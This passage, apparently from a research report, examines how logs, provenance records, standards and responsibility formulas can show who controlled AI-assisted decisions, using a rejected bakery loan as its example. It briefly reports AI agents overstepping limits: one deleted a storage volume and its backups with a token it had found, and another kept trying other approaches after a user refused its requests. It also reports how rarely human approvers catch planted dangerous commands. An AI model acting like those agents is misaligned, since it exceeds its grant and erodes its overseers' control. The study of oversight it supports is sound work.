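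This design would show whether writers name their own side in only about a third of the accounts or in far fewer. It would also show whether the same officer mentions the AI more when explaining a default than when explaining a repaid loan. Incident databases can't show this because they contain no repaid loans.

Testing the prediction about shared control and thin records requires an experiment, because banks that keep poor records probably differ from other banks in many ways. Researchers could have working loan officers process simulated files with a system that contained planted errors. They would randomly assign whether the system only advised or also prepared the action for approval, and whether people could consult the log when they wrote their accounts. The researchers would then measure how often two people's accounts of the same decision named different causes. To have an 80 per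 cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 60 per cent, the study would need about 97 decisions in each group, and more if the same officers contributed several decisions.

With planted errors, the researchers could also show some officers a file with the wrong recommendation and others the same file with the right one, a comparison that a bank's own logs lack. The difference in rejections would be the average effect of the error. Giving another group a human adviser would show whether the disagreements had anything to do with AI. The reports would also need consequences. If the officers' bonuses depended on how a manager judged their reports, they would have the same reason to protect themselves as the officer who rejected the bakery.

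## What a log must record to show who had control

To show that a user had control, a log must record evidence of the user's knowledge, time, means and authority as well as the result. A reviewer would need such a log to check the officer's account of the bakery's rejection. Many organisations will not have one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and only 20 per cent reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

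### What to record at each step

Who has authority is mostly settled before work on a task begins, so the log should start with the system's instructions and permissions. For each one, it should record who set it, when, and what the setting was before. It should include settings that nobody at the organisation chose. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the setting for when the agent must ask before acting can come from the user, an administrator or Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026 unless someone had chosen another default. In that mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. An agent might therefore have asked a user before deleting a file on 13 August, then deleted a similar one on 15 August without asking,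 even though the user had changed nothing. A log entry that reads "mode: auto" would not show whether the user, an administrator or Anthropic had chosen that mode.

The log should also record the model's version and settings, because developers update their systems and a score of 81 in March may come from a different model than the same score in June. The bank's cut-off of 70 is also a setting, but it should have its own entry under the bank's name because the developer did not choose it.

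The log should hold the data the system received, or at least a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It can confirm that a stored copy matches what the system received, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. It also helps to record what the bank had but did not supply. If the system received the bakery's monthly accounts and misread them, the fault lies mainly in the model. If the bank sent only a figure for how much income varied, its data feed was part of the problem.

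A log needs separate entries for the AI's output and what the user's screen showed. The scoring system produced the number 81, and the bank's software turned it into "reject". If the bank stored only the score, it could not later show whether the officer saw the reason, a warning or a link to the accounts. A screenshot is a simple way to record this, provided it includes what she could see only by scrolling down.

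The log should show when the user opened the file, when she was active in it, and how many other files were waiting. It should keep the AI's draft alongside the final version so that a reviewer can see each edit, and record refusals as well as approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A log that stopped at the refusals would make the practitioner appear to have had more control than they did.

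Finally, a log must record both the actions and their effects, because the two can differ. In the PocketOS case, a log of the agent's commands would show that it deleted one storage volume, but not that the volume's backups were lost too. That information would have to come from the cloud provider's records.

### Which record answers which question

| Disputed question | Record that answers it | What the record leaves open |
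|---|---|---|
| Who gave the agent this access? | The permission in force, who granted it and when, and whether it came from a user, an administrator or a default | Whether that person understood how far the access reached |
| Who decided that 81 meant "reject"? | The history of the cut-off, with names and earlier values | Whether the choice was reasonable, and who asked for it |
| Which system produced the score? | Model version and settings | Why it produced that score |
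| Did the AI have the right information? | The data supplied, and a list of what was available but left out | Whether the AI made any use of it |
| Did the user see the warning? | The screen's contents, how long they were visible, and whether the user scrolled to the warning or opened it | Whether she read it, understood it or believed it |
| Was approval a real check? | Time on the file, pages opened, edits, past refusals, and results on planted errors | What she considered in this particular case |
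| Did the user change the AI's work? | The versions before and after each edit | Who first had the idea for the change |
| Could the user have stopped it? | Whether an override was available and worked, the time before the action took effect, and the number of files waiting | Whether her manager would have held an override against her |
| What did the agent do? | Its commands, and the responses of the systems that received them | Effects on systems that kept no log, and whether the user wanted the result |

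Most of the gaps in the right-hand column concern what somebody understood or intended. More detailed logging can give evidence of this, for example by showing that a warning was on screen for half a second, but it cannot prove it.

### Why an approval click is weak evidence of control

An approval shows that someone with the authority to refuse did not refuse. Companies tend to read more into it because it is the only entry in which a person appears to accept the decision as their own.

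Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether the user refuses it. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing human approval with its automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to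 lose than ordinary users. Low stakes cannot easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, since the stakes were the same throughout. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a higher rate of refusal among people who do not work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action approved those seven 40.3 per cent of the time. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 requests, or about eight seconds each.

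Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They mostly chose "ask", and when the assistant asked about one of the seven, they approved it 66.8 per cent of the time. The strictest participants had chosen "never" and so did not see the requests, which may account for some of the difference. A bank's rule requiring officers' approval therefore does not show that the officers used it to stop anything. Some of these approvals were probably genuine choices, though. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would want it to.

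A reviewer also cannot infer that someone checked an approval because they are careful in other parts of their work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61 per cent of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 per cent among the other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent), perhaps because they used agents in riskier ways. All these figures are self-reported, and people may understate a habit that sounds careless.

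The meaning of an approval depends on what the user was shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not tell the user enough. For example, someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in that script without seeing it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely than others to approve destructive commands without close review, which suggests that people check better when they have something concrete to check.

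One click can also approve many later actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that some coding tools distinguish a one-off approval from permission that lasts for a session or longer. A log should record which kind the user gave. Otherwise a reviewer may think the user approved fifty actions separately when a single decision covered them all.

### What review times show

A short review time can be strong evidence that no real check took place. In a lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna, patients alleged that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that an algorithm had marked for rejection. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports around 300,000 such claims over two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna said it had built the system to speed up approvals of certain routine claims. A federal court allowed the case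 to go ahead in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

Longer times, such as the loan officer's four minutes, are harder to interpret. A ProPublica article republished by the doctors' group PNHP describes internal Cigna dashboards from early 2022, which listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Some Cigna medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

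Records of many decisions together give more convincing evidence of who had control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that a system whose users approve as a formality is more autonomous than its official description. To detect this, it proposes checking how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows the consequences, and how well a sample of the reviews was done. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds two measures, which are how many planted errors reviewers catch and how their override rate compares with the machine's known error rate. It also recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

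If the bank's score is wrong on 5 per cent of files, it will make about 50 errors in a thousand. Officers who departed from its advice only twice corrected at most two of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, but that is too strong for a short run of cases. The score has a 36 per cent chance of making no errors in 20 files, and in a longer run its errors might be impossible to spot from the files. Even a good measure of an officer's habits does not show what she did when she rejected the bakery.

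### Provenance records and how they break

Unlike an event log, a provenance record traces one piece of work, such as the officer's note on the bakery, back through the people, systems and materials that produced it.

The most general format is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published in 2013. It uses three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as the accounts, the score or the note. An activity is something that happens over time, such as scoring or editing. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. The bank's software would link them as follows:

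1. The scoring activity used the accounts and generated the score.
2. The drafting activity used the score and generated a draft note. The AI system carried it out on behalf of the bank.
3. The editing activity used the draft and generated the final note. The officer carried it out.
4. The final note derives from the draft.

An investigator can follow the links from the final note back to the accounts. But PROV only defines how to write the links down, and a program has to detect and record them. If the officer copies "irregular income" into an email, or types it from memory, the email is a new entity with no link to the score unless her software adds one.

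The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, designed Content Credentials, which are signed records of how an image, video or document was made and edited. The program that creates a file writes a list of statements about it, such as which tool made it and whether AI generated it, then computes a hash of the content and signs both the list and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can later use the signer's public certificate to check whether the content or the statements have changed. When someone edits the file in a program that supports the format, that program adds a new signed list that refers to the old one.

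If someone alters the content without signing it again, the check fails and reveals the alteration. Removing the credentials altogether is harder to detect, because the file then looks the same as one that never had them. A screenshot does not carry them over, and some websites delete them when people upload a file. An invisible watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the credentials, if the creator added one and it survives. Retyped text carries nothing over. Even an intact signature shows only that the signer made the statements, so a program that wrongly recorded a paragraph as human-written would still produce a valid credential.

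Version-control software can show which account last changed a line of code but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, not whether a person or an AI made the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording this. It labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. Because the line numbers refer to one saved version of the program, tracing a line requires finding the version in which it last changed and looking up the range that contains it in that version's record.

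An optional hash of the lines lets a tool recognise them after someone moves them, but renaming a single variable changes the hash. Programmers also sometimes rewrite a project's history, which gives the saved versions new identifiers, and Cursor's draft leaves each tool to decide how to handle that. Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production* advertises labels that survive such rewriting. No tool of this kind can detect AI code that a developer reads in a separate chat window and types in by hand, because the editor registers only a person typing.

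The "mixed" label also doesn't show how much a developer changed, since it can apply to one who corrects a single character or one who rewrites nearly everything. All three formats also track text and files more reliably than ideas. If someone puts an AI's idea into their own words, a record of who wrote each sentence will list the result as human. Without a link to the earlier conversation, the record will contain the same error that people made in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues.

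### Standards for logging

An investigator comparing the bank's records with the developer's needs both to use the same terms, which they may not do if each organisation designs its own log. The most relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, from the two main international standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of a draft, lists what an entry can contain: a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a level of severity. It gives a user's override as an example of an event type and allows screenshots as entries. It also defines a "transfer of control" as a handover of control, whether or not anyone then exercises it. This definition covers the officer who receives authority over a decision but has no time to use it.

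The draft tells organisations to select which events to log according to risk. A bank might therefore not log what its officers saw if its risk assessment considered only technical failures and not the officers' position.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support the logging rules in the EU's AI Act. It covers, among other things, events that help deployers monitor a system. It has a separate clause on the people who review results, but places it among the special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

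In June 2026 neither standard was final. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that the companion was open to comment from national bodies. If the response was positive, the European standards organisations could after that skip the companion's formal vote under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gave a publication date of June 2027.

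Software engineers have a more detailed vocabulary in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation from start to end. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out how to record a call to a model, and related conventions cover agents and their use of tools. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the AI conventions still had "Development" status on 21 August 2026, with no official release since they moved to their own repository in June. Field names have changed between versions, including the field that names the AI provider (Greptime, 2026), so an investigator comparing logs from different years may have to translate between them. The conventions mainly describe what the software did, so a span can show that the model took two seconds to answer without showing how long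 the officer looked at the result.

These conventions include fields for an agent's name and identifier, but an identifier helps only if the agent also uses it with other systems. If an agent signs in as the person operating it, the other system's log will show the person's name. An existing web standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, can avoid this by allowing a token, or digital pass, to name both the person and the program acting for them. The standard would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent used a token it had found.

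### A log of the bakery decision

A short log of the officer's decision might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:14:05 | Setting: show "reject" for scores above 70. Set by P-04, lending policy |
| 4 June, 14:02:10 | File opened: bakery, $40,000. Officer L-17. Files left today: 44 |
| 14:02:11 | Input: 12 monthly income totals. Type of business: blank |
| 14:02:12 | Output: score 81, "irregular income". Model version 4.2 |
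| 14:02:13 | Screen: "Reject", 81, "irregular income", link to accounts. Warnings: none |
| 14:02:40 | Accounts opened at page 1 of 6. Closed after 35 seconds |
| 14:06:10 | Decision: reject. Override available. Edits: none |
| 17:00:00 | Rejection letter sent |

The March entry shows that someone in the lending policy team, not the developer or the officer, chose to label scores above 70 "reject". This weakens the head of lending's claim that the system only advises. The entry does not show whether P-04 had the developer's manual or who asked for the cut-off.

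When the officer opened the file, she had 44 files to finish and just under three hours until five o'clock, or about four minutes per file. She spent four minutes on this one, roughly what her workload allowed. The log cannot show whether her manager would have let her leave some files until the next day.

The input entry also suggests that the bank bears some responsibility. The system had the monthly totals but not the type of business, so it was less likely to detect a seasonal pattern. The model might have given the same score with that field filled in, and the log can't show whether it would have.

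The output and screen entries match, so the bank's software passed on the score and the reason without changing them. The screen showed no warning, which supports part of the officer's version of events. But it also had a link to the accounts, and the next entry shows she used it. If the monthly figures were on page 3, she closed the accounts before reaching the evidence that would have helped the baker. The reviewer would need a stored copy of the accounts to know which page the figures were on.

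The log then has no entries for almost three minutes. She may have been thinking about the application, reading a paper file or answering the telephone. At 14:06:10 she rejected the bakery's application. An override was available, so she had the authority and the means to decide otherwise. The earlier entries give mixed evidence about whether she had enough time and knowledge.

The letter went out almost three hours later. The log does not record whether the software let officers withdraw a decision before five o'clock. If it did, she had more than the four minutes to change the outcome. The log also has no entry for the warning in the developer's manual about seasonal businesses. To find out who received that manual, the reviewer would have to search the purchasing department's email.

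## Calculating each party's share from the records

The log of the bakery's rejection shows a score, a cut-off and an officer's click, but not how much each mattered. Researchers have proposed two main ways to calculate this. One measures how far each party was from being able to change a single decision alone. The other measures how much of the variation in outcomes over a long run of decisions came from the person. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same officer, so a reviewer needs to know which method produced a given number.

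### How close each party came to deciding the outcome

Lawyers call the counterfactual test the "but-for" test. Under this test, neither of two things counts as a cause if each alone would have been enough to produce the outcome, as with the score and the rule against young businesses. The same can happen with a user and an AI. Suppose the bank rejects any application that scores above 70 or that the officer turns down. If the bakery's application scores above 70 and the officer also turns it down, neither the score nor the officer's decision counts as a cause.

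The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting an investigator change some other facts before asking the question. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter made a difference. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed it. Each of the eleven was therefore a cause under the repaired test. The officer and the score were also causes, since either would have been decisive without the other. The investigator can only make changes that leave the outcome the same when the party's own act stays as it was. Otherwise, those changes might be producing the difference.

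Chockler and Halpern turn the number of changes into a degree of responsibility:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the party's act becomes decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, the six winning voters each have a degree of 1, and the five losing voters, who did not cause the result, each have a degree of 0.

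The loan officer's share depends on how the bank makes its decisions. In every row below, she rejects the bakery, the score is 81, and the bakery is two years old.

| Who or what can reject an application | Other changes needed (k) | The officer's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the officer, after seeing the score | 0 | 1 |
| The officer or the score | 1 | 1/2 |
| The officer, the score or a rule against businesses under three years old | 2 | 1/3 |

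The first row matches the bakery's log. In that row, the officer may not be the only one with a degree of 1. If she would have approved the loan without the word "reject" on her screen, the score and the cut-off were also decisive, and each gets 1. If she would have rejected it anyway, the score and the cut-off each get 0. The degrees therefore don't have to add up to 1, so nobody can use them directly to divide a bill for damages.

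The officer did the same thing in all three rows, and her degree fell only because the bank added other ways to reject the baker. Chockler and Halpern see a use for low degrees in engineering, where a degree of 1/3 for each of three components means that the system keeps working if any two fail. At the bank, the same redundancy would keep a mistaken rejection in place even if one of its causes were corrected. A deployer could lower everybody's degree by adding crude automatic rules, so a low degree is a poor excuse for the organisation that designed the process.

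Timing can change the result too. Suppose that the score is only advice and that the three-year rule runs overnight on files that are still open. The officer rejected the bakery at 14:06, so the rule never ran on its file. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it before the second arrives. The second throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, and likewise the rule did not cause the rejection. The officer's degree of responsibility is 1 if the investigator may suppose that she approved the loan and the rule then failed to run, but 1/2 if the investigator must assume that the rule works as designed. A time-stamped log can establish that she acted first, but not which of these comparisons is reasonable.

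Other researchers have tried to narrow the choice. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a version that considers what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. If the bank's files nearly always state the type of business, the blank field in the bakery's file would stand out as a cause more than the officer following her screen. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses two kinds of counterfactual. The first would change the officer's click but nothing else about her day, including the 44 files waiting. The second would change whatever must have been different earlier for her to click "approve", which could include the workload.

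Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting, averaged over the situations she thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The man who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

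If the officer thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the bakery was sound, her degree of blame for rejecting a sound business is 0.2. If page 3 of the accounts would have raised her estimate to 90 per cent, the baker's lawyer could argue that the figure should be 0.9, because she should have read that far. Chockler and Halpern describe the same argument about a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. The log shows that the officer closed the accounts after 35 seconds, but choosing between 0.2 and 0.9 requires a standard of conduct, which the formula does not contain.

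Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. This makes it a plausible model of ordinary judgement but doesn't show that it is fair. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they think moral questions require both.

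### How much of the outcome varied with the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the degree of responsibility applies only in retrospect, to one known set of actions. They wanted a number that designers could use in advance to estimate a person's average contribution over many uncertain cases. Their main example is autonomous weapons.

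Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. To find the person's share, take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the automation's whole part, meaning the information it collected, its analysis and its choice. Then divide by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

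Human share = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, and the vertical bar means "given". In the model, whatever the automation leaves undetermined is assumed to come from the person. When the system only recommends and the person decides, her share is the uncertainty about her decision when the recommendation is known, divided by the uncertainty when it isn't.

Suppose the bank's system recommends approval for half of its files and rejection for the other half, and an officer overrides 5 per cent of each kind at random. Half of her decisions are then approvals, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision 95 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty that remains is

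−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

Her share is therefore 0.29. The same calculation for other override rates gives:

| Recommendations the officer overrides | Her share |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (two files in a thousand) | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share is higher than the override rate in most rows because even occasional overrides make every decision less predictable. In the last row, the officer always does the opposite of what the system recommends, so anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision perfectly.

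These overrides are random, so they don't improve the decisions. An officer who overrode exactly the 5 per cent of recommendations that were wrong, with equal numbers wrong in each direction, would also have a share of 0.29. One who decided every file by tossing a coin would have a share of 1. The share measures how much an officer influences decisions, not whether that influence makes them better, so a bank that rewarded a high share would encourage its officers to decide unpredictably.

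Even as a measure of influence, the formula has a flaw, because it credits the system for agreement that the system may not have caused. Suppose half of all applicants are sound, the officer and the system each judge 90 per cent of both sound and unsound applicants correctly, their mistakes are independent, and the officer never looks at the system's score. The two will still agree on 82 per cent of files, and the formula will give the officer a share of only 0.68, even though the system had no effect on her. Douer and Meyer call this share the person's "unique" contribution, which is a fair name, but the rest may not have come from the machine.

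The calculation also assumes that the person, the system and the mix of cases stay the same. If the developer updates the model in June, a reviewer should not pool decisions from March and July. Douer and Meyer advise caution when conditions change or there are too few observations to estimate the probabilities. They find that the human share is often low even when a person has the final say, and conclude that policies that simply require a human "in the loop" are misleading.

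### Comparing what people think with what they did

Most experiments on credit and blame have no measure of what each person actually contributed. Douer and Meyer (2020) had one in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, and they asked both users and onlookers to judge the user's responsibility.

Thirty pairs of engineering students took part in a simulated factory quality check. One student in each pair, the user, judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green alarm signal. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two alarms for 100 items each. One alarm was right 87 per cent of the time, and the other 69 per cent, which was about as good as the user would be alone. Both students then answered questions about how much the user had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

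| | Accurate alarm | Less accurate alarm |
|---|---|---|
| User's share if using the alarm optimally | 12% | 69% |
| User's measured share | 49% | 81% |
| Users' rating of their own contribution | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Onlookers' rating of the user's contribution | 3.1 | 4.2 |

With the accurate alarm, users should have left nearly everything to it, but they interfered so much that their share was four times the optimal one. Their ratings still reflected what they had done, falling by 2 points when they moved from the weaker alarm to the better one. The onlookers' ratings fell by only 1.1 points, although they had watched every decision. If we convert the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, the users' ratings differed by 33 points between the alarms and the onlookers' by 18, while the measured share differed by 32. This comparison is rough because the students did not give their ratings as percentages,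 and it can't show whether either group's ratings were too high or too low overall. It does suggest that onlookers made too little allowance for how good the alarm was.

Users rated their own ability at 4.3 and the less accurate alarm's at about 3.7, though the two were equally good. Douer and Meyer infer that users attributed bad outcomes more to the alarm's characteristics than to their own limits. That is plausible, but Douer and Meyer did not ask users who was at fault for a particular mistake. The experiment gives a benchmark for contribution in general, but nobody has yet used it to check what people say about their failures.

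In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), 60 students did the task without an onlooker. Some could distinguish the items well and others poorly. With the accurate alarm, the poor judges had a measured share of 46 per cent, where 12 per cent was optimal, and this larger share went with worse decisions than they would have made by simply obeying the alarm. The students again judged their contribution fairly accurately, but their ratings depended more on how good they thought the alarm was than on how much they had contributed. A loan officer who wrongly believes the score is excellent might understate her own part for the same reason.

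The 2019 paper also shows that the designer's choices can alter the user's share. An accurate alarm that goes off too readily gives many false warnings, so a user has to rely more on her own judgement. For a poor judge, the optimal share rises from 12 to 73 per cent, though the alarm distinguishes good items from bad ones just as well as before. Similarly, the bank's lending policy team partly decides how much correcting the officers have to do when it sets the cut-off for "reject" at 70.

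These participants were all students who learned at once whether each answer was right, and 40 per cent of the items were defective. A bank officer gets slower feedback, and the manager judging her has rarely watched her work. Douer and Meyer report that in a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified. The study behind this finding, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes itself as an initial step.

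### Why an average cannot decide one case

Suppose the officer's records give her a share of 0.29, averaged over all her decisions, including those where she overrode the system. She followed the system when she rejected the bakery, but we can't tell from the average whether it persuaded her or she would have rejected the bakery anyway. Similarly, each marksman has a one in ten chance of holding the live bullet before they fire, but afterwards one of them has killed the prisoner. Somebody has to examine the rifles to find out which one.

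A reviewer can get closer by studying the bakery's file alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw advice with a control group who did not, to estimate how often people accept it. The bank could give the bakery's file to 200 other officers and show the score to half of them. If 60 of the 100 officers without the score approve the loan, and 20 of the 100 with it do, the score has changed the decision of 40 of the 60 officers who would have approved, an acceptance rate of 67 per cent.

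Of the 80 officers who rejected the bakery after seeing the score, 40 would have rejected it anyway, assuming the score never turned a rejection into an approval. The chance that the score was decisive for any one of the 80 is therefore 50 per cent. The reviewer probably cannot learn more than this from an average about the one officer whose account is in dispute. That officer may also be more careful, or more easily swayed, than the 200 who took part.

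Averages are better evidence about the bank than about this officer. If the score leads 40 in every 100 officers to reject a sound business they would otherwise have approved, the bank has a problem with its system, whatever this officer was thinking.

### Recording the answer before the advice

Evidence about the single case has to come from the officer herself, before the system can influence her. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard three-stage design in which the person gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Ren's students followed the same order with ChatGPT.

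If the officer's first answer was "approve" and her final answer was "reject", the score probably changed her decision, and both she and the score have a degree of responsibility of 1. If she had already written "reject", the score fails the but-for test. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds a check on merit by comparing the person's first and final answers with the correct one. This gives four categories: keeping a right answer when the AI is wrong, wrongly giving it up, accepting a correction when the AI is right, and wrongly refusing it. The categories distinguish an officer who often changes her mind for the better from one who often changes it for the worse.

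According to the paper, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice already agree. The officer who wrote "reject" and then saw "reject" might have been about to open the rest of the accounts, but stopped because the score reassured her. Her first answer shows only that she reached that view without the score, and she might have changed her mind after another ten minutes of reading.

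A first answer is also not quite what she would have decided if the bank had no system. She may take less care because she knows advice is coming, and earlier scores may have shaped her judgement, as the AI's answers did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

Writing the answer down may also change the final decision, because someone who has committed to "approve" has a position to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people who had initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers controlled for which answer was correct. But everyone in the analysis had given a first answer, so it can't show that giving one made people more stubborn. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often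 discount advice far from their own first judgement, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed at first.

The bank could measure the effect by asking officers for a first answer on a random tenth of its files. If officers override the system more often on those files than on the rest, recording first answers has changed their decisions. The bank might welcome that, since it wants officers to notice wrong recommendations. A reviewer would still have to remember that officers gave the first answers under slightly different conditions.

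### Finding the faulty step in a run by several AI agents

The bank could also split the system's work among several AI agents. One might collect the bakery's accounts, a second summarise them and a third write the recommendation. When the recommendation is wrong, somebody has to find out which agent made the mistake and at which step. Reading the logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it.

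Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures by 127 systems of AI agents. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and where there are several, they take the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels, and sometimes disagreed until they had discussed a case. The best automated method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the best result for the exact step was 14.2 per cent. The step is harder to identify because one agent may act many times in a run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can pick the wrong step and still name the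 right agent.

Accuracy has improved a good deal since. In June, *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46 per cent of runs by Who&When's automatically generated systems and 29.1 per cent of runs by its one hand-built system. In November, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 91 per cent on a newer collection of 6,257 failures, but researchers had planted the errors in those runs. On two collections of natural failures, the same method found the step in 27 and 37 per cent of cases.

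Planted errors may be easier to recognise. RecordRoute learns from the wording of each log entry, and it still found 87 per cent of the planted errors after Duan and colleagues hid the task descriptions and masked the content words. When they tested it on types of agent system left out of its training, it found only 49 per cent, no better than always choosing the last step. *ReCast* (2026), another recent method, varied similarly, scoring 84 per cent on one collection and 27 to 36 per cent on TraceElephant, one of the two collections of natural failures that Duan and colleagues used. The general-purpose models that RecordRoute beat were small ones from 2024, so its lead over them is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

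A mistake often shows up somewhere other than where it began. In the bank's case, the first agent might drop the summer months from the accounts, and the false statement that the bakery earns little would appear only in the third agent's text. An agent may also make an error that a later one corrects. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, therefore start from the final result and work back through what each agent handed to the next. They tested the method on Who&When and on 1,140 longer runs, which averaged 156 steps. In the main tests it was about 2 to 3 points more accurate than the best rival method, and the model doing the analysis processed 66 to 90 per cent less text. A deployer that wants to trace mistakes this way should log the hand-offs between agents as well as each agent's output.

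For now, these methods are better at producing a shortlist of steps than at picking the right one. In one of the two natural collections, RecordRoute's top three choices included the right step 78 per cent of the time. That would save an investigator hours of reading, but the first choice is wrong too often to use in a report that names who was at fault.

Choosing the earliest error would also favour some parties if a bank applied the rule to people. Somebody in lending policy set the cut-off in March, three months before the officer opened the bakery's file. If the cut-off was a mistake, the rule would place all the blame on lending policy and none on the officer. It would rarely select whoever acted last, which in most advisory systems is the user, whereas a rule based on the last chance to prevent the harm would nearly always select the user. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which part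 of a system to repair, and the earliest error is a sensible place to start. Dividing credit and blame is a different purpose. For ambiguous failures, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark that allows for more than one perspective.

The labels also have a weakness. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly, but their experts inferred this from the logs. Correcting the suspected step and rerunning the agents from there would test this more directly.

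## What the AI's explanations, replays and internals can show

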